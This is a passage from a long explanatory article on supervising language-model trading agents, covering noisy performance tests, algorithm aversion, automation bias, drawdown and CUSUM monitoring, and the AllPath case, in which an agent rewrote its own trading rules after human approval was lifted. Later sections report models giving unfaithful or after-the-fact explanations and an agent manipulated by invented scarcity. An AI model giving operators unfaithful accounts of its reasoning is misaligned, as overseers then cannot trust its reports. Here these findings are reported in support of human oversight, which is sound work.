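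The same model's results can vary a lot between runs. Wang ran the same models repeatedly over the same periods, changing only the random seed, and the returns of two such runs differed by 5.2 points on average. The best and worst models in the 2026 part of the test were only 8.7 points apart. *AlphaForgeBench* (2026) points out that nobody can repeat a live contest this way, because each trading day happens once. According to the organiser of Alpha Arena, the winner pulled ahead only at the very end, so a slightly shorter contest would have had a different winner.

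A longer test is of limited help. With about a year of daily prices, Wang's estimate of an agent's risk-adjusted return had a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points a year, so an agent would need an edge of around 14% a year to be distinguishable from luck. Detecting a real edge of 5% a year would take more than eight years, and the agent's owner would have replaced the model long before then.

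### What larger tests found in 2026

Researchers can learn more by scoring each decision, as Wang did for 91 simulated runs of six small and mid-size models, covering 2020, 2022 and most of 2026. Over the next five trading days, the agents' 9,101 buys and sells did slightly worse than the market on average, and half beat it. They did about as well as randomly chosen shares from the same industries.

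From 2 January to 11 November 2026, the six models' average returns ranged from −0.6% to 8.1%, while a fund tracking the S&P 500 gained 12.1%. Much of the gap came from holding cash, since the agents had only 57% of their money in shares on an average day.

The active models preferred shares with good news, but the news didn't help them. When Wang withheld the headlines from two of the models, their returns barely changed. An operator should therefore be wary of an agent that justifies a purchase with a list of encouraging headlines.

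An operator can't count on an agent to hold its shares through a crash either. In the simulation of 2020, the agents had 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak in February and 14% at its low in March. By the end of June, after most of the rebound, they were back to only 42%. They sold low and were slow to buy back even though their training covered 2020.

The agents were much better at following instructions. When Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep 30% in cash in uncertain or falling markets, the share of its money in stocks fell by about 30 percentage points on average, and fell in all six pairs of runs. So the agents may be more useful for carrying out a strategy than for inventing one. But this evidence comes from one researcher's simulation, which left out the companies' largest models.

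Larger models might not do much better. In *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and two Qwen 3.7 models the same 416 situations from real trading and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. *When Agents Trade* (2025) also found, in live tests in crypto and shares, that the choice of model mattered less than the design of the agent built around it.

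Barton and colleagues work for DXRG, a laboratory that runs trading agents for customers. They report that in August 2026 its agents made money on 41% of their completed trades, compared with 50% for human traders on the same crypto exchange. The agents mostly traded simulated money and paid no slippage (the cost of getting a worse price than expected), so they would probably have done worse in real trading. However, the human traders came from a leaderboard, which may favour successful traders.

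### What this means for an override

If an agent's choices are no better than coin flips, an operator who is right 52% of the time should be right more often than the agent when they disagree. But an edge that small may not cover the cost of trading, and the operator could get the market's return from an index fund without supervising an agent. An agent's poor trading is therefore a better reason to stop using it than to veto individual orders.

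An owner may do more good by checking an agent's settings than by judging its individual trades. Of 6,400 positions that Barton and colleagues examined, 205 ended in liquidation, which means the exchange closed them by force because losses had used up the customer's collateral. Those 205 accounted for 74% of the gross losses. Agents that chased rising prices at the maximum trading frequency held only 11% of all positions but had 62% of the liquidations. Agents that chased rising prices at lower frequencies had no liquidations in 411 positions. Owners might have avoided many of these losses by lowering the trading frequency.

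In an earlier DXRG tournament with real money, 16% of 3,454 active accounts made a profit after a 2.3% fee on each trade. Among the 87 owners who adjusted the settings but never chatted with their agent, 41% made a profit. Those owners chose to work that way, so the difference may reflect who they were, but it does not support the idea that talking to an agent more makes it trade better.

### An agent that proposed its own rules

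*AllPath* (Zhang, 2026) describes how one person reviewed a personal trading agent. The agent has run since August 2026 on a paper account, trading simulated money at live prices. It also manages a copy of the operator's real holdings, but it can't place orders for the real ones.

Each strategy is a text file containing the reason for an investment and the rules for trading it. A sample file for the chipmaker Nvidia has a rule to buy $8,000 of shares if the price drops below $205 and another to sell everything if it drops below $170. Ordinary code checks the rules against market prices every 15 to 60 minutes. Each night, a language model (Claude Opus 5) reviews the day and can propose changes to the reasons and the rules.

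The code accepts a proposal if it passes three checks. The file must be unchanged since the agent read it, the new version must have a higher number, and the agent must not have changed the settings that control how much it can do without permission. Separate limits apply to the size of orders. Neither the checks nor the limits test whether a new rule is a good investment.

From 11 to 27 August, every proposal from the nightly review also needed the operator's approval. The operator accepted four and vetoed two. One accepted proposal fixed a serious mistake in the Nvidia strategy. The strategy file set the target investment at 0.2, meaning 20% of the account, but set the buying limit at 12, which the code treated as 1,200%, so the limit could never have stopped a purchase. The agent noticed the error in its first review and proposed the correct figures.

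The operator's decisions took a median of 8.8 hours, ranging from 11 minutes to more than three days over a weekend. Waiting overnight does little harm when a change is proposed after the market has closed. Orders are more urgent, and some of AllPath's also need approval. The agent recorded that approval took roughly 20 to 120 minutes, and that a sale of Micron shares triggered above $1,050 went through at $1,038, about 1.1% lower.

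A slip of that size on the $5,000 bank order from the running example would cost $57, nearly twice the $30 benefit of waiting for an operator who is right 70% of the time. But prices can move in the operator's favour during the wait, and the agent's note covers only trades where they moved against the agent.

### The two vetoes

Both vetoes concerned chipmakers, TSMC and Nvidia. Under its rules, the agent was to buy their shares after a fall to set price levels, but prices had climbed so far above those levels that the orders were unlikely to go through. The agent proposed buying both stocks closer to the current price and raising the limits on the size of the Nvidia investment. Both proposals passed the code's checks.

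The operator refused because they believed that the semiconductor industry moves in cycles. They thought the rally was temporary and the right response was to wait for prices to come back down.

This was an opinion about the market, like the operator's worry about the bank's property loans in the running example. It wasn't private information, because anyone can read about the chip industry's past booms and busts. The belief may have been right, but it could justify refusing almost any purchase of chip shares during a rally. The two vetoes are effectively one bet, because they rest on the same belief.

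Zhang argues that no check below the human could settle such a disagreement. That is true of AllPath's code, but the operator could have written the belief into the strategy files, which the agent reads every night. The agent could then have considered that belief before proposing a purchase. This would have been closer to Simons's rule of improving the model instead of overriding it.

### After the operator stopped approving changes

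On the evening of 27 August, the operator let changes from the nightly review take effect without human approval. By 2 October the agent had made 56 of them, 32 on the paper account and 24 on the copy of the real holdings, each within about two minutes of proposing it. The code rejected none of them. A drawdown breaker would have restored the approval requirement after a large enough loss, but the account never lost that much.

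Changes that came out of the operator's chats with the agent still needed approval. The operator accepted 53 of these 57 proposals and rejected one, and newer versions replaced the other three. The high acceptance rate is unsurprising, since the operator had taken part in the conversations that produced the proposals.

The operator kept reviewing what the agent had done overnight. The agent automatically added 19 rules, and the operator deleted 11 of them after a median of eight days. Zhang concludes that human oversight still happened, but later.

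The 11 deletions involved fewer than 11 separate judgements, because on 31 August the agent added much the same rule about options to four strategies, and on 8 September the operator removed it from all four. Those four deletions each came after eight days, so they strongly influence the median. A deletion also doesn't prove that a rule was bad, because the operator may have been reorganising the strategy. The agent also edited the conditions of existing rules 67 times, and nobody restored any of the previous values.

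Reviewing rules after they take effect lets the operator see how they behave, but it also means a bad rule can trade for about a week before the review. That costs nothing on a paper account, but with real money a rule that bought too much could do a lot of damage in eight days.

### Faults that passed every check

Zhang lists 20 faults that arose in building and using AllPath, six of which appeared in live operation. The operator found the most instructive ones by hand.

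In one case, all four live strategies spent days marked as drafts. The system didn't monitor drafts, so none of the stop-losses (rules for selling after a price fall) could work. Every page of the website showed the strategies as normal, so an operator who relied on it would have thought the account was protected.

In another case, the system displayed the time it had submitted an order as the time the trade took place. The system submitted the order at 16:27 on a Monday, after the market had closed, and the trade took place at 09:34 on Tuesday. The operator misunderstood the account's position for 17 hours.

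During the weeks without approval, the broker sent replies that looked successful but contained no order number. AllPath recorded the orders as submitted, although none existed. This used up five rules that could each fire only once, so those rules would not have triggered another attempt. The operator discovered the problem by reading the agent's journal.

Approving proposals wouldn't have revealed any of these faults. An unmonitored stop-loss produces no order to approve, and a sensible order can still fail to reach the market. To find such problems, the operator has to keep comparing the system's reports with the broker's records, even when the agent can trade without permission.

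An operator who is good at this kind of checking may still be poor at judging when chip shares will fall.

### Why AllPath can't show whether the vetoes paid

AllPath had one operator, who was also the study's first author. The system's records include the decisions and their times, but the operator did not write down the reason for the vetoes until 12 September, more than two weeks after the second veto. Later price movements could have influenced the explanation.

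Two vetoes out of six proposals is also a very small sample, consistent with a long-run veto rate anywhere from about 4% to 78%. The periods with and without approval came one after the other, in different markets, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of removing approval.

No money was at risk on the paper account, so AllPath's operator was under far less pressure than Renaissance's executives were in August 2007. Zhang notes that financial stress could make a reviewer more vigilant, or more anxious and more likely to override the agent.

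Zhang doesn't report the account's returns, arguing that seven and a half weeks is too short to support any claim about performance. That is reasonable, but it leaves out what an operator would most like to know. Share prices are public and both vetoed proposals named a price level, so someone with the full files could estimate what the purchases would have earned. Even an exact figure would cover only two trades, both based on the same opinion about chip shares.

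## Why do operators override at the wrong times?

An operator can err by rejecting a good decision or by accepting a bad one. She might veto a sound order because the agent lost money last week, or approve an order based on a faulty price because the last hundred orders were fine.

Experiments suggest that people are most likely to make the first error after watching an algorithm fail. Professionals may also make it to impress their employers. The evidence on the second error is less direct, but long runs of good results and controls that make it effortless to accept the agent's decisions seem to encourage it.

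### After the algorithm makes a mistake

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) studied it in five experiments with almost 2,400 people. In the first, participants played business school admissions officers and predicted how well real students had done, using information such as test scores and work experience. A statistical model made the same predictions from that information.

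One group of participants made 15 practice predictions and learned the results. A second group watched the model make predictions and learned its results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

The model did better than people in all five experiments. People's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's when they predicted students' success, and 90–97% larger when they ranked American states by number of airline passengers. Yet in all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. People who saw both sets of results were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better.

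People lost confidence in the model after its mistakes more reliably than they lost confidence in themselves after their own. In the first experiment, people who had seen no predictions rated their confidence in the model at 3.04 out of 5, while those who had watched it make predictions rated theirs at 2.49. Pride can't fully explain this, because people also turned away from the model when the alternative was another participant's predictions.

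One of the airline experiments suggests that people expected too much of the model. Those who had seen no predictions thought it would rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it managed about 6. People who had watched it lowered their estimate to about 15, but still expected it to do better than they would. Among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect prediction, 63% of those who had not seen it perform chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. People seem to have judged the model against their expectations when they should have compared its performance with their own.

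An operator can easily do the same. An agent that is right 55% of the time makes 45 mistakes in 100 trades, and she sees all of them in her account. If she is right 52% of the time, she would make 48 mistakes on the same trades, but she never sees those unless she writes down her own prediction for each trade.

### Letting people make small changes

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (*Management Science*, 2018). In one experiment, described in an early draft, 288 people predicted how school students had ranked in a maths test, on a scale of 1 to 100. When they had to accept all of a model's predictions or none, 32% used the model. When they could change each prediction by up to 10 points, 76% used it.

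In another experiment, 47% of people used the model when they couldn't change its predictions, 71% when they could change them by up to 10 points, and 68% when they could change them by only 2. People seemed to want some control but to care little about how much. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) found a similar effect when people predicted demand for rental bikes, where being able to adjust the predictions raised the share who used the model from 51% to 74%.

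Having some control also made people more tolerant of mistakes. In the draft's last experiment, only people who couldn't change the predictions became significantly less satisfied with their method after learning how far off it had been.

Changing the model's predictions did little for accuracy. People did better mainly because more of them used the model, and too much freedom to make changes increased error. In the second round of the last experiment, people who could change each prediction by up to 10 points had an average error of 17.9 points, compared with 20.3 for those who could change them without limit and 24.5 for those who ignored the model. Participants chose their own method, but the researchers randomly offered them either limited or unlimited changes, and those offered limited changes did better.

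An operator who can resize any order by up to 10% can't do much damage, and she may be less tempted to halt the agent after a bad week. But a 10% limit also prevents her from refusing a whole order when she should, such as when the bank's auditor has just resigned. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that large changes can improve accuracy when people have important information that the algorithm lacks.

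### When good advice suddenly fails

Ben David, Resheff and Tron (2021), in *Explainable AI and Adoption of Financial Algorithmic Advisors*, studied how people react to a sudden failure. In their online game, 449 people each ran a lemonade stand for 14 days. Every day they saw a weather forecast and the price of lemons, then decided how many cups to make. From day 3, they could switch to an adviser's recommended number.

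The advice was perfect until day 7, when it recommended ten cups and nobody wanted any. The share of players who followed the advice rose from 60% on day 3 to 85.5% on day 7, then fell to 61% on day 8. By day 10 the share had recovered only to 66%, although the advice was accurate again.

Some players believed that their advice came from a human expert. By day 7, an algorithm with no explanation was ahead of this expert by 16 percentage points. After the failure, the algorithm was at 54% and the expert at 56%, so the algorithm lost more support for the same mistake. Ben David and colleagues nevertheless report no algorithm aversion, because at the start people were as willing to take advice from the algorithm as from the human.

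The failure cost a player only about 10 cents in unsold lemonade. An operator who loses thousands of dollars may react more strongly, or may think harder about whether the agent is still worth using.

### Overriding to look skilled

Professionals have another reason to override. Weitzner models a worker who sees an algorithm's forecast before making his own and wants to look as skilled as possible to his manager. The worker knows whether he is better or worse than the algorithm, but the manager sees only the two forecasts and the outcome.

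In one of Weitzner's examples, the algorithm is right 60% of the time, skilled workers 62% and less skilled workers 55%. Half the workers are skilled. The firm would do best if skilled workers used their own judgement and the others always followed the algorithm, which would make its forecasts right 61% of the time.

That arrangement can't last. If only skilled workers overrode the algorithm, a single override would prove a worker's skill even if his forecast turned out wrong. If a worker followed the algorithm and was right, the manager would put the chance that he was skilled at only 38% (0.62 ÷ 1.62). The less skilled workers would therefore start overriding too.

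As they do so, an override becomes weaker evidence of skill. Let γ be the probability that a less skilled worker follows the algorithm when he disagrees with it. After an override that proves right, the manager's belief that the worker is skilled is

vH / (vH + (1 − γ) × vL)

where vH and vL are the accuracies of skilled and less skilled workers. Similar formulas cover the other outcomes. The model reaches equilibrium when a less skilled worker who disagrees with the algorithm expects the same reputation whether he follows or overrides it. In the example, this happens when γ is about 1.5%, so less skilled workers override the algorithm in 98.5% of their disagreements with it. The formulas then give these beliefs:

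| What the worker does | Manager's belief that he is skilled if the forecast is right | If it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the algorithm | 52.7% | 45.3% |
| Overrides it | 53.4% | 46.2% |

An override looks slightly better in both columns. But when a less skilled worker disagrees with the algorithm, he is right only 45% of the time, so overriding also makes him more likely to end up in the "wrong" column. The two effects cancel out, and the manager's average belief is 49.4% whether or not the worker overrides. The firm's forecasts are right 58.5% of the time, less often than the algorithm alone.

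Less skilled workers override more often when the algorithm is less accurate. They lose less by defying a weaker algorithm, and skilled workers also disagree with it more often, which makes an override look more like a sign of skill. Even a good trading agent is only slightly better than chance, so a trading desk should expect many such overrides.

Weitzner expects the problem to be small where workers make frequent decisions, because the firm soon learns who is skilled. Trading desks make plenty of decisions, but their results are so noisy that the firm may still learn slowly.

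In theory, a firm could remove the motive by paying workers a fixed wage, although this might attract less skilled applicants. It could also hide the algorithm's forecasts from managers, but on a trading desk, managers would then have no record of what would have happened without an override.

Weitzner offers no data from trading desks. The model fits the finding that most bail judges did worse than an algorithm when they overrode it, but the judges may simply have made mistakes. The worker in the model cares only about his reputation, whereas a trader who receives a share of the profits has a reason to follow a better agent, and a private investor has no manager to impress. Concern for reputation could even tempt traders to approve everything, if their firm blames them more for a failed override than for a loss the agent caused.

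### Accepting bad decisions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, even when the output is wrong. It can be hard to tell apart from a sensible decision to save time, because faults are often rare.

Suppose an agent submits 20 orders a day for approval, and one order in 1,000 contains a data fault. The operator will see a fault about once every 50 trading days. If she needs three minutes to check an order, she will spend about 50 hours checking for each fault she catches. If the fault would cost $200, her checking saves $4 an hour, and she could reasonably skip it. If the fault would cost $10,000, her checking saves $200 an hour. Even then, she will find nothing on 49 days out of 50, and she may conclude that checking is a waste of time.

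The lemonade game offers some evidence that people readily stop checking. On day 11, it introduced an autopilot that chose the number of cups without showing it to the player. The share of players who used the autopilot or accepted the adviser's advice themselves jumped to 94%, only four days after the failure. Ben David and colleagues suggest that people were glad to hand over responsibility for a difficult decision and that the low stakes made this easier.

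This does not prove automation bias. The adviser had a good record apart from day 7, so relying on it may have been the best choice. Even on day 7, the forecast was sunny and ten cups looked sensible, so players had no obvious way to spot the mistake. Measuring automation bias would have required bad advice that an attentive player could recognise.

People don't always start out suspicious of algorithms. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) argues that people often prefer algorithmic judgement to human judgement, although it also reviews studies in which people trusted their friends more to recommend books, films and jokes. The participants who expected a model to rank 30 states correctly also trusted it too much before they saw it perform, since it ranked only 6 correctly.

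The same operator could therefore make both errors. A customer who connects a new agent to her brokerage account might approve every order for a month because nothing has gone wrong, then start rejecting good trades after the first large loss.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

An explanation can help an operator find a mistake if it gives her something to check, but it can also just make the agent more persuasive.

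In the lemonade game, everyone received equally good advice, but the descriptions of it differed. On day 3, 73% of players took advice described as having "90 percent certainty", compared with an average of 57% for the algorithm's other explanations. After the failure on day 7, the share of players taking the advice fell by 41% when the advice had no explanation, 21% when it came with the claim of certainty, and 16% when it came with a list of the kinds of data the algorithm used.

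Players were also willing to pay about 77% more for the algorithm's advice when it came with any of the explanations. None of the explanations helped them judge whether that day's number was right, and the claim of 90% certainty came with the disastrous recommendation too. That claim may have prepared players for an occasional mistake, but the list of data can't have done so. But the differences after the failure are weak evidence, because they were barely statistically significant and the researchers made many comparisons.

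Bohlen and colleagues tested a more informative explanation by showing some of their 280 participants graphs of how temperature, time of day and other factors changed the model's forecast of bike rentals. Among participants who had to choose whether to use the model, 64% of those who saw the graphs chose to use it, compared with 60% of those who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The French robo-adviser's charts had no clear overall effect on acceptance either.

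The graphs didn't clearly help people correct the model. Participants who could change its predictions freely were off by an average of 97 bikes if they had seen the graphs and 103 if they hadn't. The model alone was off by about 80, so both groups tended to make its predictions worse. Bohlen and colleagues showed the graphs only before the task began, and an explanation of each prediction might have been more useful. They estimate they would have needed about 1,300 participants to detect an effect as small as the one they observed.

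Neither experiment used a language model, which can write a fluent argument for each trade and respond to the operator's objections. These abilities could make its mistakes easier to find or easier to miss. The most useful parts of its explanation are the ones she can check elsewhere. For example, if the agent recommends the bank because its share price has halved, she can look up whether the shares have split. She couldn't check a paragraph about the bank's excellent prospects as quickly.

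### When distrust is reasonable

Some of what looks like algorithm aversion is sensible. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, the model judged students more accurately than the participants did, and the participants had no information that it lacked. The students that participants judged for the bonus came from the same pool as those in the practice round, so the model's past accuracy was a good guide to its future accuracy.

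A trading operator may be in a very different position, because she may know about the auditor's resignation or the market may have changed. If an agent learned from a period of falling interest rates and starts losing money when rates rise, those losses are much stronger evidence against it than an ordinary losing trade. They occurred outside the conditions in its training data, and the operator has good reason to expect more while rates keep rising.

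The operator also bears the losses. The participants could lose only a small bonus, while an operator who has borrowed money could lose her whole account. That risk can justify refusing an unusual order that is probably good, but it doesn't justify refusing routine orders.

Rejecting an algorithm is a mistake only if the algorithm is good. That remains unproven for language-model agents, so a customer who refuses to rely on one is not necessarily showing algorithm aversion.

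These arguments are easy to misuse, because after a loss an operator can nearly always find a reason to think the market has changed. She can test herself by asking whether she would stop trading on her own judgement if it had caused the same loss. Many participants in the 2015 experiments would have failed this test. They lost confidence in the model after its smaller mistakes, but most kept confidence in themselves after making larger ones.

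## How can an operator tell a faulty agent from a losing streak?

An operator usually can't tell from the losses alone. Even a good agent loses money often, so it can take years of returns to tell that one has stopped working. A fault in the agent's data or orders may be visible within minutes, so an operator worried by a loss should start by comparing the agent's data, orders and positions with outside records.

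### How often a good agent loses

Suppose an agent with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1 manages $100,000, and its yearly profit has a standard deviation of $10,000. A ratio of 1 means that its average return above cash equals its volatility, so it earns an average of $10,000 a year more than cash. If its returns follow a bell curve, it still does worse than cash in about 16% of years, when its return falls more than one standard deviation below average.

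Losses are more common over shorter periods because average profit shrinks in proportion to time, but volatility shrinks only with the square root of time. Over a month, the agent earns $833 on average with a standard deviation of $2,887, so it loses money in 39% of months. It loses money on 47% of days.

Even a terrible month is weak evidence that an agent is faulty. Say an operator thinks there is a 5% chance that the agent has lost its edge, so that its Sharpe ratio is now zero. The agent then loses $5,800 in a month, and a good agent has a month that bad only about once in eight years. The operator should raise her estimate to only 9%, because an agent with no edge would rarely lose that much either. The loss would be stronger evidence of a fault if the fault could also have made the agent take bigger risks.

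### How long it takes to detect a lost edge

Suppose she waits T years and then checks the agent's average yearly profit. Measured in units of annual volatility, that average has a standard error of 1/√T. She wants to wrongly condemn a good agent only 5% of the time, so she puts the line 1.645 standard errors below 1. She also wants to catch 80% of agents whose Sharpe ratio has fallen to 0, so the line has to be 0.842 standard errors above 0. Both conditions hold when

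√T = 1.645 + 0.842, so T ≈ 6.2 years

The line is then at an average profit of about $3,400 a year above cash. If she wants to catch 90% of failed agents, she has to wait 8.6 years. *Certified Alpha Capacity* (Bonacorsi, 2026) proves that no test with a fixed deadline can meet such targets with less data. The paper is about whether a new trading signal can be shown to work before it fades, but the mathematics is the same.

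The time needed to detect a drop in an agent's Sharpe ratio is inversely proportional to the square of the drop. A fall from 2 to 0 takes about a year and a half to detect, and a fall from 1 to 0.5 takes almost 25 years. Using daily returns instead of monthly ones hardly helps, because they cover the same number of years. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) notes that a firm making thousands of trades a day can gather enough evidence in months, whereas a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 0.6 needs roughly 11 years before that ratio can be distinguished from zero.

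These figures are approximate because real returns don't follow a bell curve exactly. Extreme losses are more common than a bell curve implies, and volatile days tend to come together. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio Inference under Volatility Clustering and Heavy Tails* (López de Prado, Porcu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula that allows for both. In *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* (2002), Lo warned against the usual shortcut of multiplying a monthly Sharpe ratio by √12 to get a yearly one.

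### How deep a drawdown is normal

An operator watching her account is more likely to notice its drawdown (the fall from its peak). Rej, Seager and Bouchaud (2017), in *You are in a drawdown. When should you start worrying?*, worked out how large a drawdown a good strategy should expect. For a strategy with a ten-year history, they found a 5% chance that the current drawdown is deeper than about

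1.5 / SR annual volatilities

and a 5% chance that it has lasted longer than about 2.14 / SR² years, where SR is the Sharpe ratio. For the agent above, the limits are $15,000 and just over two years. If its Sharpe ratio were 0.5, the depth limit would be about $30,000, and there would be a 5% chance of a drawdown lasting seven years or more. Rej and colleagues believe that managers and investors tend to underestimate how bad a normal drawdown can be.

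The 5% applies to a single moment chosen in advance. An operator who checks every day will see a good agent pass the $15,000 limit about once every nine years, so this is more likely than not to happen within a decade.

When a drawdown passes the limit, the operator may be seeing bad luck, the agent's Sharpe ratio may be lower than she thought, or its returns may not follow a bell curve. The test can't separate bad luck from a lower Sharpe ratio, but it shows how low her estimate of the ratio would have to be to make the loss unremarkable, which is about 0.75 for a $20,000 drawdown. The agent may never have been as good as its historical tests suggested, in which case nothing has broken.

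The speed of a loss also helps an operator tell a fault from bad luck. For a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1.6, Rej and colleagues calculate that a drawdown of 0.95 times its annual volatility is very unlikely to take less than about two months. If an agent loses that much in a week, the operator should check whether it is taking more risk than she intended.

### Adding up small shortfalls

CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", is a method from factory quality control that adds up small shortfalls until they cross a line. For the agent above, the operator would update a running total each day:

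total today = the larger of 0 and (total yesterday + $20 − today's profit above cash)

The $20 is halfway between the average daily profit of a good agent ($40) and that of an agent with no edge ($0). The total keeps drifting back to zero while the agent is good. If the agent loses its edge, the total rises by about $20 a day on average, although the daily swings are much larger. She investigates when the total reaches a limit she set beforehand.

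| Line | Average wait for a false alarm | Average time to detect a lost edge |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1.7 years | 10 months |
| $15,000 | 4.5 years | 19 months |
| $20,000 | 10 years | 29 months |
| $25,000 | 19 years | 40 months |

These times assume that returns follow a bell curve and that the running total is zero when the agent fails. CUSUM gives a result sooner than the six-year test partly because it allows more false alarms. Thomas Philips, Emmanuel Yashchin and David Stein, who proposed using it to monitor fund managers, reported that it can detect in 40 months a manager who merely matches the market. People often say this takes 40 years. But a CUSUM that fast will also raise a false alarm about every seven years for a good manager whose excess return is half its volatility.

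For any given rate of false alarms, the method is the fastest available. In this example, though, a plain drawdown limit is nearly as good. A drawdown is the same running total without the $20, and a $15,000 limit would detect the lost edge in about 30 months with a similar rate of false alarms. Both methods improve on instinct mainly because the operator sets the threshold before the losses start.

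CUSUM also helps her find the cause. *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) explains that the change is unlikely to have happened before the total was last at zero. If that was on 3 March, she can look for software updates, new data suppliers or rule changes since then.

### What false alarms cost

If the operator halts the agent for three months after every alarm, each false alarm costs her $2,500 of expected profit. With the line at $10,000, false alarms cost her about $1,300 a year. Moving the line to $20,000 cuts that to about $250 a year, but she takes 19 months longer to stop an agent that has no edge. During those months she takes risk for no reward and pays the agent's trading fees.

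Permanently dropping a good agent would cost much more. Morgan Stanley Investment Management's *When Good Managers Stumble* (2025) tested CUSUM on fund managers who had previously outperformed most of their peers. After an alarm, the manager failed to recover over the next three years in only 52.8% of cases, so an investor who fired every manager at the alarm would have been right about half the time.

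Comparing the managers with similar ones raised the accuracy to 59.5%. Managers were most likely to recover if they had beaten their closest peers and those peers, despite a good long-term record, were also doing badly. This is the firm's own research, with no independent test. An operator could make a similar comparison by running a simple public strategy of the same type alongside her agent. If both lose money, as many similar funds did in August 2007, the market is a more likely cause than her software.

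*How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, describes the mistake of reading a test's error rate as the probability that a strategy works. If 100 out of 1,000 agents have lost their edge, a test with a 5% false-alarm rate that catches 80% of failures would flag 80 of those agents and 45 of the 900 good ones. More than a third of its alarms would be false.

### Signs of a malfunction

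Other evidence arrives much faster than returns. The table ranks six warning signs by how strongly each one justifies a halt.

| Sign | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Positions don't match orders | The agent's records show $5,000 of a bank's shares, but the broker's show $25,000 | Halt all trading |
| Trades outside the mandate | An agent limited to shares buys options | Halt all trading |
| Impossible or stale data | A share price stays frozen for an hour while the exchange reports trades at other prices | Halt every strategy that uses the data |
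| Abnormal order rate | An agent that usually sends 20 orders a day sends 400 in ten minutes | Halt until someone can explain it |
| Inputs unlike the training data | Interest rates are at 5%, but the agent learned from rates below 3% | Reduce order sizes or require approval |
| A known change in market structure | A regulator bans short-selling in bank shares | Halt only the strategies that depend on the old rules |

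The operator should first check for a mismatch between the agent's records and the broker's, because the agent calculates each order from the holdings in its own records. If those records omit a completed $5,000 purchase, the agent may buy again and again. The operator should allow a little time for recent orders to reach both sets of records, but a mismatch that persists casts doubt on every later order. The comparison has to use the broker's own records, since AllPath's records showed orders that had never existed.

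A trade outside the mandate means that a limit either failed or was written incorrectly. The fault is just as serious if the trade makes money.

Bad data justifies halting only the strategies that use it. An impossible value, such as a negative share price, is more conclusive evidence of bad data than a frozen one, which may be correct if the exchange has suspended trading in the share.

The order rate is more ambiguous, since a busy market can produce a burst of legitimate orders. But a runaway agent does more damage with every order, and a ten-minute halt usually costs little, so the operator should halt the agent at a lower probability of a fault. She should compare the rate with past busy days as well as with the average.

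Unfamiliar inputs are weaker evidence of a fault because an agent may handle them correctly. A linear regression will apply the same weight to a 5% interest rate as to a 2% one, which may or may not be right. Unusual values are also common when an agent has many inputs. If it uses 200, and each has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of looking unusual on a normal day, at least one will look unusual on about 18% of normal days.

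A new market rule comes last because it isn't direct evidence about the agent, but it can still be decisive for one strategy. For example, a fund that shorts bank shares can't continue as before under a short-selling ban. The operator usually knows when the rule takes effect, so she can halt that strategy beforehand and judge its later results separately.

Automatic checks for all these signs need sensible limits. Thomas Bzik, a statistician writing for the standards organisation ASTM, notes that checking a measurement every four minutes, with an alarm at anything more than three standard deviations from normal, would produce nearly one false alarm a day. This kind of check, called a Shewhart chart, judges each reading separately. According to *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), it gives the best chance of catching a change at the moment it happens, so it suits a sudden burst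 of orders better than CUSUM does.

### What a language model's reasons can reveal

A language-model agent can also explain its trades in writing. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) uses agents' written plans to study why they trade as they do, but says researchers must first check that the text isn't "cheap talk".

A model's explanation doesn't always include what influenced its answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who put hints in 445 logic puzzles. The model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but fewer than 2% of the helpful ones. So if an agent's explanation leaves out a headline, the operator can't conclude that the headline had no effect.

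A model's explanations may become less reliable as its decisions get harder. *TriEx* (2026) compared models' explanations in games with their actual moves and with objective facts such as the odds of winning. As the games became more complex, the models more often justified their moves after the fact. Choosing a portfolio from thousands of shares is probably no easier to explain accurately than choosing a move in a card game.

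An honest explanation can describe a bad decision. In a test from *Loyal Agents* (2026), an agent agreed to an investment because it believed only three allocations remained that quarter. The other party had invented the shortage to pressure it. The agent cited its source correctly, so a check that it had reported its evidence faithfully would have found nothing wrong.

Trades that are each well reasoned can still add up to a bad portfolio. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) describes a model that favored pairs of shares that tend to move together, and justified each share using only facts about that company. An operator could approve buying shares in two banks, each for a good reason, without noticing that she had doubled her bet on property loans.

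An operator can still find a fault by checking the agent's explanations against its orders and the exchange's prices. The agent is faulty if it says it is selling to reduce risk but its order is to buy, or if it quotes a price the exchange never showed. The operator learns much less when the explanations match the records.

She also shouldn't start asking for explanations halfway through a test. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that asking models to explain a risky choice could change the choice. Four of the seven reasoning models tested were very stable, but the other three changed in at least some conditions.

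### Running the same decision again

The operator can learn more by repeating a decision. She saves all the agent's inputs, including the instructions, prices and news, and reruns the agent on them several times with its connection to the broker switched off. If it buys the bank's shares in 19 out of 20 runs, the decision is stable. If it buys them in only 11, the original order was close to a coin toss.

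Asking an agent the same question a few times isn't enough to show that its answers are consistent. An agent that would buy 70% of the time has a 37% chance of giving the same answer three times in a row.

Some variation in an agent's trades is normal. When Barton and colleagues ran the same trading situations three times, Claude Fable 5 changed which asset it traded, or whether it bought or sold, in 35% of cases. The two Qwen 3.7 models did so in about 90–95%. *AlphaForgeBench* explains that tiny differences in the computer's arithmetic can change outputs even at the setting meant to remove randomness. One different trade can then change the trades that follow.

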